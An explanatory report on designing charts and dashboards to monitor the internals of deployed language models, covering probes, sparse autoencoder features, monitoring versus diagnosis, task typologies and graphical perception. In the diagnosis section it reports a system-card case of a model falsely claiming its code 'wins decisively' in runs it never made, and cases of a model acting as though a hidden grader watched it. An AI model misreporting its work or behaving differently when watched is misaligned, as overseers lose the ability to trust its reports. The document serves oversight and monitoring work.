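# Designing visual displays for monitoring the internals of trained AI models

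## What a monitoring display shows and how its design is divided

A monitoring display for an AI model is a chart, or a screen of charts, that lets a person follow what happens inside the model. Most of these models are large language models, which are neural networks that take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produce a reply one token at a time. To produce each token, the network computes a very large number of intermediate values, layer by layer, which engineers can record, summarise and draw. Designing these displays draws on interpretability research, which studies what the values inside a neural network represent, and on information visualisation, which studies how people get information from pictures.

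In *Visualization*, Tamara Munzner (2022) defines a visualisation by its purpose of helping people carry out tasks more effectively, and says it is suitable when a person in the loop needs details. She illustrates this with Anscombe's quartet, four small data sets that have matching means, variances and correlation (0.816) but look very different when plotted. Someone who saw only these statistics would think the four sets were the same.

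### The internal signals

At each layer, a language model holds a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for every token. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, uses *d* for the length of the vector and *n* for the number of tokens, so one prompt gives a *d* by *n* table of numbers at each layer. If *d* is 4,096, a 500-token prompt gives about two million numbers per layer. The numbers can be positive or negative, and none of them is labeled.

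Attention weights involve more data. In the attention step, the model draws on earlier tokens to process the current one, and an attention weight is the share of attention that one earlier token receives. A model computes these weights separately in many "heads", and each head's weights for the current token add up to 1. *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026) describes a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B, that has 28 layers of 16 heads, each attending over every earlier token. With 16,384 tokens of context, the model's 448 heads compute about 7.3 million weights to write one more token. Each weight links two tokens, so the data form a network of weighted links.

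A probe cuts all this down to one number. It is a small classifier that engineers train to read one property from activation vectors, for instance whether a request concerns a cyberattack. In the linear version that Kramár and colleagues use as a baseline, the probe multiplies each entry of a token's vector by a learned weight, adds up the products and averages the result over the tokens:

score = (1/*n*) Σ *w* · *x*ⱼ

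Here *w* is the list of learned weights and *x*ⱼ is the activation vector of token *j*. A further step maps the score to a value between 0 and 1, and a threshold turns that value into a yes or a no.

Two charts labelled "probe score" can differ even when they come from the same activations, because the scores may be averaged differently, so the label should name the averaging rule. Suppose four tokens score 0, 0, 4 and 0. Their mean is 1. An exponential moving average that adds half of each new score to half the previous average runs 0, 0, 2, 1 and peaks at 2. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic chose a moving average for live use because the system then has to store only one number between tokens. They also found that some smoothing is necessary, since one token with an extreme score could otherwise flag a whole harmless exchange.

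Sparse autoencoders do the opposite and increase the number of dimensions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rebuild each activation vector from a few directions in a large learned set. Each direction is called a feature. For any token, nearly all features are zero and the rest are positive. Researchers usually give each feature a text label. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third party's summary of Anthropic's work, lists "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion" among the labels.

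The last kind of record is the output, meaning the reply and simple facts about it, such as its length or whether the model refused. Outputs are not internal, but a probe score is hard to judge without the text that produced it.

The sizes used here come from an invented running example. An operator offers a language model to the public and records its activation vectors, each containing 4,096 numbers, at one layer. The model writes 100,000 responses a day, or about 4,170 an hour. For each response, the operator stores the activation vector averaged over the tokens, one probe score between 0 and 1, and the highest value reached by each of 16,384 sparse autoencoder features. Software summarises all of these data by the hour. The operator does not keep attention weights because they would take up far more space than the rest.

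| Signal | Values per response | Values per day | Data type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged activation vector | 4,096 | about 410 million | quantitative, positive or negative, unnamed |
| Probe score | 1 | 100,000 | quantitative, 0 to 1; yes or no after a threshold |
| Feature values | 16,384 | about 1.6 billion, mostly zero | quantitative, zero or above; each feature has a text label |
| Output | one text, with its length and a refusal mark | 100,000 texts | text; quantitative (length); categorical (refused or not) |

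### Monitoring, diagnosis and exploration

People use these records to answer different questions, and in monitoring the question is whether a running system has changed. Nobody knows in advance whether or when it will, and most hours look like the hour before. The engineer on duty in the running example wants to find out within seconds whether this hour's scores differ from normal.

Diagnosis starts from an event that someone has already noticed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an example. An early version of the model had rewritten the computer opponent in a browser game, and its reply claimed that the second version "wins decisively" in the model's own runs, although the chat had no means of running code. Anthropic's investigators used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that converts an activation vector into a sentence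 or two of English. At the tokens in question, its output included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session". Because this output is generated text, it is better treated as a lead than as a measurement. The procedure is typical of diagnosis in that the investigator examines a few tokens from one transcript and can take as long as needed.

Exploration does not start from a particular event. In the same assessment, investigators looked for any gap between internal signals and visible text, without a list of the gaps they expected. Claude sorted findings from many transcripts into groups, and people reviewed the groups. One group contained cases in which the model behaved as though a hidden grader were checking its work.

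Laboratories do not use "monitoring" and "diagnosis" consistently. In the contents of Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, "feature activation monitoring" is part of a follow-up on isolated instances of deception by omission, which makes it diagnosis. A chart for diagnosis can be dense and slow to read, but that would be a serious fault on a screen that someone checks every hour.

### What laboratories watch live

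The laboratories' documents of 2025 and 2026 give a fairly clear answer about live use: it is rare, and it consists of probe scores.

At Anthropic, Cunningham and colleagues run a linear probe on every exchange while the model is still writing. When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a separate classifier, a language model trained for this purpose, and bases its decision on a weighted sum of the two scores (0.55 for the probe, 0.45 for the classifier). They tested the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025 in a shadow deployment, running it alongside the existing service. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. At those rates, the operator in the running example would see about 230 escalations and two flags an hour.

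By September 2026 Anthropic was using the same design against cyber misuse of Claude Fable 5.1, with a probe that screens all traffic. Google DeepMind has put misuse probes into the public versions of Gemini, though the study by Kramár and colleagues covers only probes on incoming prompts. The evidence about OpenAI is only indirect. Cunningham and colleagues describe the first stage of OpenAI's biology safeguard as a fast topic classifier and mention no use of activations.

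Probes are preferred largely because they add almost no computation, since the model has already computed the activations they read. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on 46 layers with vectors of 4,096 numbers needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate language model. Probes can also be fairly accurate. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports a mean AUROC above 0.91 on real-world data unlike the training data. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one.

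Everything else these documents describe happens offline. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists sparse autoencoder features, attribution graphs (diagrams of how features influence one another to produce an output) and activation oracles (language models that answer questions about another model's activations) as tools for investigating behaviour before release. Anthropic also uses probes offline, such as the emotion probes in its welfare assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. Its main offline monitor, however, is another Claude model that reads transcripts.

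In the live systems, a threshold and a second classifier act on the score, and no person has to look at it. But Kramár and colleagues found that probes they trained on short prompts failed to carry over to long ones, so a change in what users send can spoil a probe that passed every test. Because the threshold itself doesn't show when it needs to change, someone needs a display to watch how the scores are distributed.

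Visualisation researchers have given little attention to monitoring models in service. *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (Hohman, Kahng and colleagues, 2018) sorts the field's work by why, who, what, how, when and where. Its "when" category has two entries, during training and after training, and none for a model in service. Much of the older design work thus comes from exploration by model developers, and a designer who borrows it has to check that it suits monitoring.

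### Marks, channels and encodings

Charts can be described with a few terms, which six hours from the running example illustrate. The operator installed a new version of the model at 03:00 during that period. The figures are invented, and each block stands for 0.01.

```
Hour     Mean probe score
00-01    ████████        0.08
01-02    ███████         0.07
02-03    ████████        0.08
03-04    ░░░░░░░░░░░░    0.12
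04-05    ░░░░░░░░░░░░    0.12
05-06    ░░░░░░░░░░░░░   0.13

█ old version    ░ new version
```

The items in this data set are hours. An attribute is a value that every item has, like a column in a table. The three attributes here are the hour (ordered), the mean score (quantitative) and the model version (categorical). A mark is a basic graphical element that represents data, and the marks in this chart are six bars. A channel is a visible property of a mark, used to show a value. Here, a bar's vertical position shows the hour, its length shows the mean score and its shade shows the version.

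The encoding is the whole assignment of attributes to marks and channels. Another designer could keep the data and change the encoding, for instance by drawing a point for each hour and using its height to show the score. An experiment would be needed to tell which encoding people read more accurately.

### Munzner's nested model

Choosing the encoding is one of several decisions in designing a display. Munzner's *A Nested Model for Visualization Design and Validation* (2009) divides the work into four levels, each starting from the result of the level above. She later called them domain situation, abstraction, idiom and algorithm.

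The domain situation covers who the users are and what problem they have, described in their own words. In the running example, an engineer on duty has to decide whether to wake the safety team. The mistake at this level is to misjudge what users need, for example by building a tool for browsing features when the engineer wanted to know whether anything had changed since midnight.

Abstraction translates the problem into general terms, specifying what data the chart will show and what task the user will do with it. A mistake at this level means showing people the wrong thing. Researchers have drawn up typologies of tasks, with entries like "find anomalies". The designer also chooses the form of the data, often by deriving new values from the raw ones. Munzner's course slides include cardinality in this step, meaning the number of items and the number of levels or the range of each attribute.

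An idiom is a way of drawing data or of letting the user manipulate it, so encodings are part of the idiom. An idiom fails when people cannot read the answer from it. For example, if the hourly values are all below 0.15 but the colour scale runs to 1, every hour will look much the same. The algorithm is the code that computes and draws the picture, and its typical fault is slowness. If the software needs ninety minutes to summarise each hour's 68 million feature values, the display falls further behind all day.

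Munzner's main point is that an error at one level passes down to every level beneath it. In the bar chart above, suppose that 40 of the 4,170 responses in one hour jump from a score of 0.05 to 0.95 because a few users have found a way round the safeguards. The mean rises by less than 0.009, which is less than one block. Bigger bars, a line in place of bars or faster code would not help, because the designer chose a measure that hides the jump. The share of responses scoring above 0.9 would have shown it at once. If two responses an hour normally score that high, the share would have risen from 0.05% to about 1%.

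Such errors are common, and Munzner thinks abstraction is often the hardest level to get right. Early designers of web visualisations assumed that people who got lost among web pages needed a map of the links between them. People can find a page without one, so the maps gave them extra work, however well they were drawn. Probe scores carry a similar risk. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites a result in which an AUROC-type measure of 0.998 did not establish that a detector was identifying malicious content. Even a flawless chart of that detector's score might therefore show something other than malicious content.

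Munzner also warns that a weak choice at an inner level can make a sound choice further out look wrong. If engineers ignore a new display, the designer may have misread their problem, or may have understood it but picked an unreadable colour scale. She therefore matches the tests to the levels: interviews and observation for the domain situation, field studies of people doing their own work for the abstraction, laboratory experiments on speed and errors for the idiom, and timing for the algorithm. A laboratory experiment with bar charts can establish that people read the bars correctly, but not that they needed them. In practice designers move back and forth between levels, and a paper sketch can expose a bad abstraction before anyone writes code.

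*The Nested Blocks and Guidelines Model*, by Meyer, Sedlmair and colleagues, later added blocks, which are the outcomes of design decisions at a given level, and guidelines, which are statements about how blocks relate. For example, "To find anomalies in an hourly series, draw a line chart" is a guideline because it relates an abstraction to an idiom. It is only as good as the evidence that people find anomalies faster or more reliably with a line chart.

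## Typologies of visual tasks

To test the guideline "to find anomalies in an hourly series, draw a line chart", an experimenter first has to define what counts as finding an anomaly. Visualisation researchers have published lists of tasks since at least 1990, partly so that designers and experimenters can use the same words. The lists differ in whether they define a task as a question about data or an operation on the screen.

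Stephen Wehrend and Clayton Lewis published an early list of visual tasks in 1990, as a grid. It pairs kinds of data, such as single numbers or vectors, with eleven tasks taken from the research literature: identify, locate, distinguish, categorise, cluster, distribute, rank, compare within entities, compare between relations, associate and correlate. Each cell lists techniques for displaying that kind of data for that task, so scientists can borrow techniques from other disciplines. *Wehrend's matrix*, a page from the computer graphics association SIGGRAPH, quotes their method, in which the user splits a problem into subproblems until each has an entry in the grid, then combines the techniques.

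Shneiderman (1996), in *The Eyes Have It*, crossed seven types of data with seven tasks: overview, zoom, filter, details-on-demand, relate, history (keeping a record of actions so that the user can undo them) and extract (saving part of the data for use elsewhere). He summarised the order of work as "Overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand". He had rediscovered this principle in several of his own projects, so it rests on one designer's experience, and he called it only a starting point. Heer and Shneiderman (2012), in *Interactive Dynamics for Visual Analysis*, later qualified it with the example of a lawyer preparing for a trial, who does better to start with the most relevant decisions and work outwards than to start with an overview of all American case law. An engineer who has just received one flagged response is in much the same position. Zooming and undoing are also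 actions that people perform on a display whatever they want to find out, so a designer who knows that users will zoom still doesn't know what they need to learn from the chart.

### Ten low-level tasks

In *Low-Level Components of Analytic Activity in Information Visualization*, Amar, Eagan and Stasko (2005) began with questions written by students on their visualisation course at Georgia Tech. In spring 2004, the students chose two of five data sets, wrote down questions about them, and then judged how well several commercial tools could answer those questions. The exercise produced 196 valid questions: 43 about 78 breakfast cereals, 14 about 987 mutual funds, 53 about 407 cars, 47 about 1,742 films and 39 about 5,164 grocery surveys. Each data set had between 8 and 15 attributes.

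The researchers grouped similar questions and refined the groups according to what the person asking wanted to know. They treat each of the ten resulting groups as a low-level task, meaning a single question to answer with a chart. The monitoring questions below come from the running example.

| Task | Definition | Monitoring question |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve value | Read off attributes of items named in advance | What was the mean probe score between 03:00 and 04:00? |
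| Filter | Find the items that meet stated conditions | Which of today's responses scored above 0.9? |
| Compute derived value | Calculate one number that summarises a set of items | What share of this hour's requests did the model refuse? |
| Find extremum | Find the items with the highest or lowest values of an attribute | Which ten responses today have the highest probe scores? |
| Sort | Rank items by some measure | How do the features rank by the number of responses they were active in? |
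| Determine range | Find the span of an attribute's values, or list its categories | What were the lowest and highest hourly means this week? |
| Characterise distribution | Describe how the values of a quantitative attribute are spread over a set | How do this hour's 4,170 probe scores spread between 0 and 1? |
| Find anomalies | Find items that depart from an expected value or relationship | In which hours was the refusal rate out of line with the mean probe score? |
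| Cluster | Find groups of items with similar values | Do the refused requests fall into groups with similar active features? |
| Correlate | Find useful relationships between two attributes | Do longer responses get higher probe scores? |

Some of these tasks are easy to confuse. Filter applies when someone can judge each item on its own. "Which cereals are high in fibre?" is a Filter question once someone decides how many grams count as high. "Which cereal has the most fibre?" is a Find Extremum question because the answer depends on all the cereals. An anomaly does not have to be an extreme value. If nearly all of a probe's scores are close to 0.05 or 0.95, a response that scores 0.5 is anomalous even though it is in the middle of the range.

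Correlate covers more than statistical correlation. Many students asked about trends over time, such as whether films had been getting longer, and Amar and colleagues counted these as correlations with time. "Has the refusal rate been rising this week?" therefore belongs under Correlate. Students also often wanted to relate a category to a number, such as country of origin to fuel economy. The researchers point out that such a relationship is less useful for prediction, since figures for American, German and Japanese cars cannot be used to predict those for Korean ones. Likewise, the gap in mean probe score between two versions of a model does not predict the score of a third.

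Longer questions break down into several tasks. To answer "Who starred in the most films in 1978?", a person lists the actors in that year's films (Retrieve Value), counts the films for each actor (Compute Derived Value) and picks the highest count (Find Extremum). An engineer might ask which feature was active in the most flagged responses today. At the running example's flagging rate, there would be about 50 flagged responses. The engineer would filter for these, retrieve their active features, count the responses for each feature and find the largest count. By writing out these steps, a designer can see that the engineer needs a ranked list of counts and that software can do everything before the last step.

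### How far the student questions support the list

The students' instructions listed kinds of analysis to recall from class discussions: identification, outliers, correlations, clusters, trends, associations and presentation. Three of the ten tasks on the list, Find Anomalies, Correlate and Cluster, match these words almost exactly. The students had also seen the tools before they wrote their questions, and knew they would have to use them to find the answers. Amar and colleagues acknowledge all of this. Correlation questions were very common even though students were told not to ask only about correlation, and the researchers suspect that the scatterplots in one of the tools, Spotfire, encouraged them.

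The instructions may have prompted some of the students' questions, which weakens the evidence for some of the ten tasks more than others. Four tasks have no counterpart in Wehrend and Lewis's grid: Compute Derived Value, Find Extremum, Determine Range and Find Anomalies. Students often asked for averages, extremes and ranges although the instructions didn't mention them, which is fairly good evidence that people want them, even if a tool that was good at averages may have helped. The instructions did mention outliers, so Find Anomalies, the closest of the four to monitoring, has the weakest support. The paper doesn't report how many questions fell under each task, so a reader cannot work out how the list would look without any questions the instructions prompted.

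Amar and colleagues acknowledge that their list is incomplete, and its largest omission for monitoring is comparison. Answering "Which cereal has more sugar, Cheerios or Special K?" takes two acts of Retrieve Value and then a judgement that one number is larger than the other, which they regard as a basic mental act below the level of a task. They also leave out "Compare the distributions of values for sugar and fat", because they consider it too abstract and subjective to be a basic task. But an engineer who wants to know whether a running system has changed is always comparing the present with the past, and often comparing two distributions.

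The list also leaves out questions that guide a wider search, such as "Do any variables correlate with fat?" A student can check all 15 attributes, but checking each of the running example's features for a correlation with refusals would take 16,384 separate Correlate tasks. Another group of questions depends on a value judgement, such as whether some funds are "better than others" or whether any of today's responses are worrying. The question about responses becomes a Filter task only after someone defines "worrying", perhaps as a probe score above 0.9.

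None of the questions came from people who monitor live systems. Amar and colleagues suggest repeating the exercise with professionals such as drug researchers or intelligence analysts, who spend more of their time forming and confirming hypotheses, and expect that this might reveal new tasks. There is little evidence that the ten tasks cover everything people want from charts. They are still useful as a vocabulary, which is how Amar and colleagues present them, and many later experiments on chart types have taken their tasks from this list.

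### Why, how and what

In *A Multi-Level Typology of Abstract Visualization Tasks*, Brehmer and Munzner (2013) argue that earlier lists of tasks confuse ends with means. Their main example is "derive", which appears on several lists and means computing new data from old. One person may reduce the number of dimensions in a data set because they want a smaller data set. Another may do it to check whether the data contain clusters. A designer who finds "derive" on a list cannot tell which of these goals to support. "Filter", "navigate" and "record" are ambiguous in the same way.

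The distinction matters for displays of model internals, where designers often draw a projection, a two-dimensional layout of high-dimensional points. Engineers rarely want a projection for its own sake. If the aim is to check for clusters, the designer should compare the projection with other ways of doing so, including non-visual ones.

Brehmer and Munzner describe every task by answering three separate questions: why someone does it, how they do it, and what its inputs and outputs are. They answer in terms that aren't specific to any one field, which makes the task abstract. They drew these terms from thirty earlier classifications and twenty other works.

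The answer to "why" has up to three levels. At the top level, a person either consumes information or produces something new, such as a label or a derived data set. Consuming information covers presenting it to others, discovering (which includes forming and checking hypotheses), and enjoying a chart out of curiosity.

The middle level classifies searches by what the person already knows. An engineer who wants the current refusal rate and knows which panel shows it performs a *lookup*. If she wants the feature labelled "avoiding suspicion" but doesn't know where it sits among 16,384 others, she has to *locate* it. If she looks through last night's data for anything odd, she is *browsing*, because she knows where to look but not what she will find. If she knows neither what she will find nor where to look, she is *exploring*.

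At the lowest level, the person *identifies* a single target from the search results, *compares* several or *summarises* the whole set. Comparison is therefore a separate task here, although Amar and colleagues excluded it from their list.

The answer to "how" names one or more methods. *Encode* means drawing the data initially. Six methods change what is already on the screen: select, navigate, arrange, change (for instance, switching the colour scale), filter and aggregate. Four more add something: annotate, import, derive and record. Filter is a method here, whereas Amar and colleagues treated it as a question that someone wants answered. Aggregating differs from deriving because an aggregate may exist only on the screen, while derived data must persist.

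Brehmer and Munzner let designers describe the "what" of a task, meaning its data, in whatever terms suit them. They require only that a description of linked tasks state the inputs and outputs, because the output of one task is often the input of the next. "Sort", for example, can mean ordering the items inside a chart or ordering whole charts on a page, so the description needs to specify what is being sorted.

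A person reading a blog after an American presidential election might use a map to compare the results in Texas and California. In the list of ten tasks, this is a series of Retrieve Value tasks. Brehmer and Munzner instead describe it as enjoy, lookup and compare, by means of encode, with the values for two known regions as the input. If the reader did not know where Texas was, lookup would become locate, and a designer would have a reason to add state names.

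Their evidence is modest. They show that the typology can describe a few cases, including one long sequence, but leave it to future work to test whether it helps people design or evaluate displays. They also say that it is not specific enough to define the tasks in an experiment on encodings. Even so, *Design Knowledge in Data Visualization* (2026) still cites it as a portable vocabulary that links why, how and what. Munzner later simplified the idea to pairs of an action and a target, an approach that *Visualization Tasks for Unlabeled Graphs* (2025) extends to networks. One such pair, "compare distributions", is short enough for a line in a design document.

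### Two monitoring questions as task sequences

The first question to translate is "has the probe score shifted since yesterday?" If the engineer asks it at 14:00, she has to choose what to compare the last hour with. The same hour yesterday is a better choice than the whole of yesterday, because people may use the model differently at night.

| Step | Why | How | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
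| 1 | Produce | Derive | About 4,170 probe scores from the last hour, and as many from the same hour yesterday | For each hour, the number of responses in each of 20 score bands |
| 2 | Discover, lookup, compare | Encode | The two sets of counts | The bands that have grown or shrunk |
| 3 | Discover, browse, identify | Select, filter | The responses in a band that has grown | A short list of responses to read |

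Step 2 counts as discovery because the engineer is checking the hypothesis that nothing has changed. She knows what she wants to see and where it is, so the search is a lookup. In the list of ten tasks, the same step would be Characterise Distribution done twice, followed by a comparison, which the list excludes. Step 3 leads into diagnosis, but on most days nobody gets that far.

Most of the risk is in step 1, where the designer decides what "shifted" means. In the earlier example, counts by score band would show the jump in 40 responses that the hourly mean hid.

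The task must also define how large a change counts as a shift. If responses scoring above 0.9 arrive independently at an average of two an hour, about one hour in 19 will have five or more by chance. An engineer who treats every such hour as a shift will be wrong more than once a day on average.

Answering "Is there a kind of response we have not seen before?" takes more steps. The sequence below follows Brehmer and Munzner's longest example, in which people use a program called Overview to sort large collections of documents.

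| Step | Why | How | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Produce | Derive | Averaged activation vectors for today's 100,000 responses and the 3 million before them | A two-dimensional position for each response |
| 2 | Produce | Derive, aggregate | The same vectors | Groups of similar responses |
| 3 | Discover, explore, identify | Encode, navigate, select | The positions and the groups | Groups that contain responses from today and hardly any older ones |
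| 4 | Discover, lookup, summarise | Select | The texts of the responses in one such group | A description of what they have in common |
| 5 | Produce | Annotate | The group and its description | A label, stored as a new categorical attribute |

Here the engineer doesn't know what she is looking for or where it is, so step 3 has to be exploration, which is slow. The label from step 5 makes later work easier. If software can assign new responses to the labeled group, then by the next morning, finding out how many arrived overnight is a lookup that takes a few seconds.

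Writing out the sequence requires deciding what "kind" means. Find Anomalies would be enough to catch a single strange response. A new kind implies a group of similar responses, so finding one also requires Cluster. A familiar kind of response that has become fifty times more common may matter more to the safety team, but neither task would detect the change unless someone also counted the responses in each group.

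The two-dimensional layout in step 1 is only one way to find new kinds of responses. Software could instead measure the distance from each of today's responses to the nearest older vector in all 4,096 dimensions, then sort the responses from farthest to nearest. The engineer would read the first fifty and look for a common theme. Experiments are needed to determine which method finds new kinds more reliably, and the answer depends partly on which features of the data the projection preserves.

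It is better for the display's designer to do this translation than to leave it to whoever is on duty. *A Multiliteracy Model for Interactive Visualization Literacy* (Molina León, Valentim and colleagues, 2026) counts "task literacy" among nine skills needed to use interactive charts. Research it reviews has found that novices fail to choose the right view for their task, and that analysts sometimes get stuck because they have no specific goal. A tool that offers every view requires an engineer to set a goal and choose the right view, even at three in the morning, when both are harder to do.

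### Waiting for an event that may never come

Both sequences start when the engineer asks a question. Much of monitoring is waiting, and neither Amar and colleagues' typology nor Brehmer and Munzner's has a proper place for it. The students' data sets were complete files, so they could not change while a student was watching. The word "monitoring" occurs once in Brehmer and Munzner's paper, as a synonym for "discover" in a long table of terms from other works. Shneiderman included time among his data types, but his tasks for it, such as finding all events before or during some period, concern events already recorded.

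Treating waiting as a short task repeated many times misses what makes monitoring hard. An engineer who checks the refusal rate every hour performs 8,760 lookups a year, each of which fits the typology. If the event comes once a year, 8,759 of those lookups find nothing, and the quality of the display depends on how little attention they take and how soon the engineer notices the event. Brehmer and Munzner's lowest level begins once a search has found its target, which is rare in monitoring. A designer who files monitoring under "discover" will tend to provide zooming and selecting, which suit discovery but do little for someone who looks up at a wall screen every twenty minutes.

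*The Now and Then* (2026), a study of displays that show current and past values together, reports no known task taxonomy for data monitoring and develops one from interviews with practitioners in fields such as healthcare, manufacturing and energy production. The taxonomy divides tasks into finding and looking up, each with or without a threshold, and covers current values as well as the amount and speed of change. In the running example, "what is the refusal rate now?" would be a lookup, and "which signals are past their limits?" would be a find task with a threshold. The taxonomy excludes explaining the cause of a problem, which the paper treats as a deeper analysis that comes afterwards. The tasks it includes are questions that someone can answer from a glance at the screen. They suit an engineer who has already decided to look at the display, but they don't cover what should prompt her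 to look.

Other designers add monitoring to their requirements themselves. *Real-Time Visual Analysis of High-Volume Social Media Posts* (2021) lists it separately from "situational awareness", the more exploratory task of staying informed about major developments. In that paper, monitoring means constantly tracking themes that the analyst has already picked. The paper also requires that the display not change too much with each update, so that analysts stay oriented, a need that hardly arises with a fixed data set. Specialists in runtime monitoring, who write software that checks other systems while they run, rarely use charts. Most of their tools present results as text, according to *Real-time Visualization of Stream-based Monitoring Data* (2022).

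Heer and Shneiderman come closest to describing a way to wait for an event. In their account, an analyst who draws a rectangle on a chart can select a range of values as well as the particular points inside it. The software can save that range and apply it to changing data, so points enter and leave the selection as their values are updated. An engineer could draw a box around scores above 0.9, and the software would select any point whose score later rises into that range. This works only for events that someone can describe in advance. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025), which covers checking recorded events against rules, has the same restriction when the rules are predefined. To find a kind of response that nobody has seen before, a person has to explore from time to time or rely on a general measure of strangeness.

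### Decisions as tasks

The engineer on duty uses the display to make decisions, such as whether to wake the safety team. *A Typology of Decision-Making Tasks for Visualization* (Brumar, Molnar and colleagues, 2024) identifies three decision-making tasks, based on 69 papers about tools for experts in particular fields. *Choose* means picking the best options from a set. *Activate* means accepting every option that meets a threshold. *Create* means putting together something new, such as a report or an explanation.

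Choose differs from Activate in the same way that Find Extremum differs from Filter. Choose ranks options against each other, so it always returns as many as the person asked for, even if all of them are poor. Activate evaluates each option separately, so it may return all of them or none. A panel showing the ten highest-scoring responses of the hour supports Choose. It will be full even in the quietest hour, so an engineer learns little from seeing ten entries there. A panel showing the responses that score above 0.9 supports Activate and can be empty.

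Activate therefore accommodates waiting better than the other typologies do, because an empty result is a normal outcome. Brumar and colleagues based it partly on a question from the decision researcher Baruch Fischhoff, "Is it time to act?", and their diagrams can show the task looping back on itself. A person or a program can carry it out. The probe in Anthropic's live system does so when it passes on exchanges that score above its threshold. However, the typology has no way to show how often the loop runs or how long a decision may take. Some people who tried it wrote these details on their diagrams by hand, and Brumar and colleagues list the missing context as a limitation.

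Nine visualisation specialists who had built decision-support tools each spent about an hour describing one of their own tools in terms of the three tasks. All of them managed it, and none thought a task was missing. Several said that the existing lists, including the ten tasks and Brehmer and Munzner's typology, were too low-level to describe what their users were doing. One remarked that "the user is not thinking about reading this bar chart". Their preference for the new typology deserves some caution, since its creators had just explained it to them and were helping to draw the diagrams. No users from the fields the tools served took part.

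The complaint about level is still convincing, but a designer needs to describe a task at all three levels. Deciding whether to wake the safety team is an Activate task. To decide, the engineer has to compare two distributions, which requires judging the heights of bars or the positions of points.

The search for new kinds of response ends in Create and closely resembles an example that Brumar and colleagues analyse. Analysts use a system called WireVis to find fraudulent bank transfers and to discover fraud strategies that nobody knew about. To discover a strategy, they choose promising accounts, pick out transactions that look unusual and then work out what the strategy might be. WireVis supports the first two steps but offers no direct help with the third. A display of activation vectors could easily have the same weakness, with good tools for finding a strange group of responses but none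 to help the engineer write down what makes it strange.

Brumar and colleagues give no rule for how finely to divide a decision and no way to compare two designs that support the same decision. They asked two of the nine specialists to redesign their tools using the diagrams, and one of the two indicated that the typology needed some link to design choices such as visual encodings.

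## How accurately people read position, length and colour

An engineer who compares probe scores from two different hours has to judge the heights of bars or the positions of points, and her judgement will be slightly off. Researchers who study graphical perception, or how people read values from charts, measure the size of such errors. They show people charts of known values, ask for a judgement and compare the answers with the true values. By showing the same numbers through different channels, such as position, length and colour, they can find out which channels people read most accurately.

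### Cleveland and McGill's experiments

The statisticians Cleveland and McGill (1984), in *Graphical Perception*, listed ten elementary judgements that people make when they read numbers from a chart. Drawing on older experiments and their own experience with graphs, they proposed this order, from most to least accurate:

1. Position along a common scale
2. Position along separate scales that don't line up
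3. Length, direction and angle
4. Area
5. Volume and curvature
6. Shading and colour saturation

They left out hue because colours such as red, green and blue have no obvious order from small to large.

Two experiments tested part of this list. In the first, each person saw 50 bar charts with two marked pieces, and judged which piece was smaller and what percentage it was of the larger. The charts showed ten pairs of values in five ways. In three, both pieces stood on the baseline, so people could compare the positions of their tops. In the other two, the pieces were segments of stacked bars that started at different heights, so people could compare only their lengths. In the second experiment, people saw sets of five numbers as bar charts and pie charts, and estimated four of the numbers as percentages of the largest. Each experiment produced usable answers from 51 people.

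Cleveland and McGill scored each answer with this formula:

error = log₂(|judged percent − true percent| + 1/8)

Suppose two hours have mean probe scores of 0.09 and 0.12, so the smaller is 75% of the larger. An engineer who judges it to be 70% is off by 5 percentage points, and her log error is log₂(5 + 1/8), or about 2.36. If she were off by 10 points, it would be about 3.34, so one extra unit of log error means she was off by about twice as many points. The 1/8 is added because zero has no logarithm, and it gives a perfect answer a score of −3.

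| Judgement | Average log error | The same in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Position, three kinds of bar chart | 1.40 to 1.85 | 2.5 to 3.5 |
| Length, two kinds of stacked bar | 2.36 and 2.72 | 5.0 and 6.5 |
| Position, bar charts shown with pies | 1.04 | 1.9 |
| Angle, pie charts | 2.01 | 3.9 |

Errors for length were 1.4 to 2.5 times as large as errors for position, and errors for angle were about twice as large. Errors of about 16 points or more were 5.3 times as common with length as with position, and 7.3 times as common with angle. Position judgements also became less accurate as the two bars moved further apart, which matters when comparing this hour with the same hour yesterday on a long chart. Technical training made no detectable difference to accuracy.

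These experiments did not test area, volume, curvature, shading or colour saturation. The list ranks colour last on the basis of theory and earlier work, although designers often cite the whole list as an experimental result. A follow-up, *An experiment in graphical perception*, tested six judgements. People were again most accurate at judging position. They judged length more accurately than angle or slope, and area least accurately.

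### The crowdsourced replication

Heer and Bostock (2010), in *Crowdsourcing Graphical Perception*, repeated the bar-chart experiment on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. They could not control participants' screens, lighting or viewing distance. They made ten charts for each of seven judgements, and 50 people judged each chart for five cents. Participants first had to pass a short quiz, because more than 10% of the answers in a pilot without one were unusable. With the quiz, only 14 of 3,481 answers named the wrong piece as the smaller.

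The five original judgements ranked in the same order of accuracy as in 1984. People judged length more accurately than Cleveland and McGill's subjects had, but still clearly less accurately than position. The two new judgements were of angles in pie charts and areas of circles. People judged area least accurately, as expected. They judged angle no less accurately than length. This went against the theory Heer and Bostock started from, but fits the 1984 list, where angle and length share a rank.

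The advantage of position over length is therefore solid for this task. Most results in the field are less certain. In *A Survey of Perception-Based Visualization Studies by Task*, Quadri and Rosen (2021) found that most of the findings they reviewed had never been replicated.

### Why people misjudge areas

Stevens's power law, named after the psychologist S. S. Stevens, relates the actual size of something, *a*, to its perceived size, *p*:

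*p* = *k* · *a*^α

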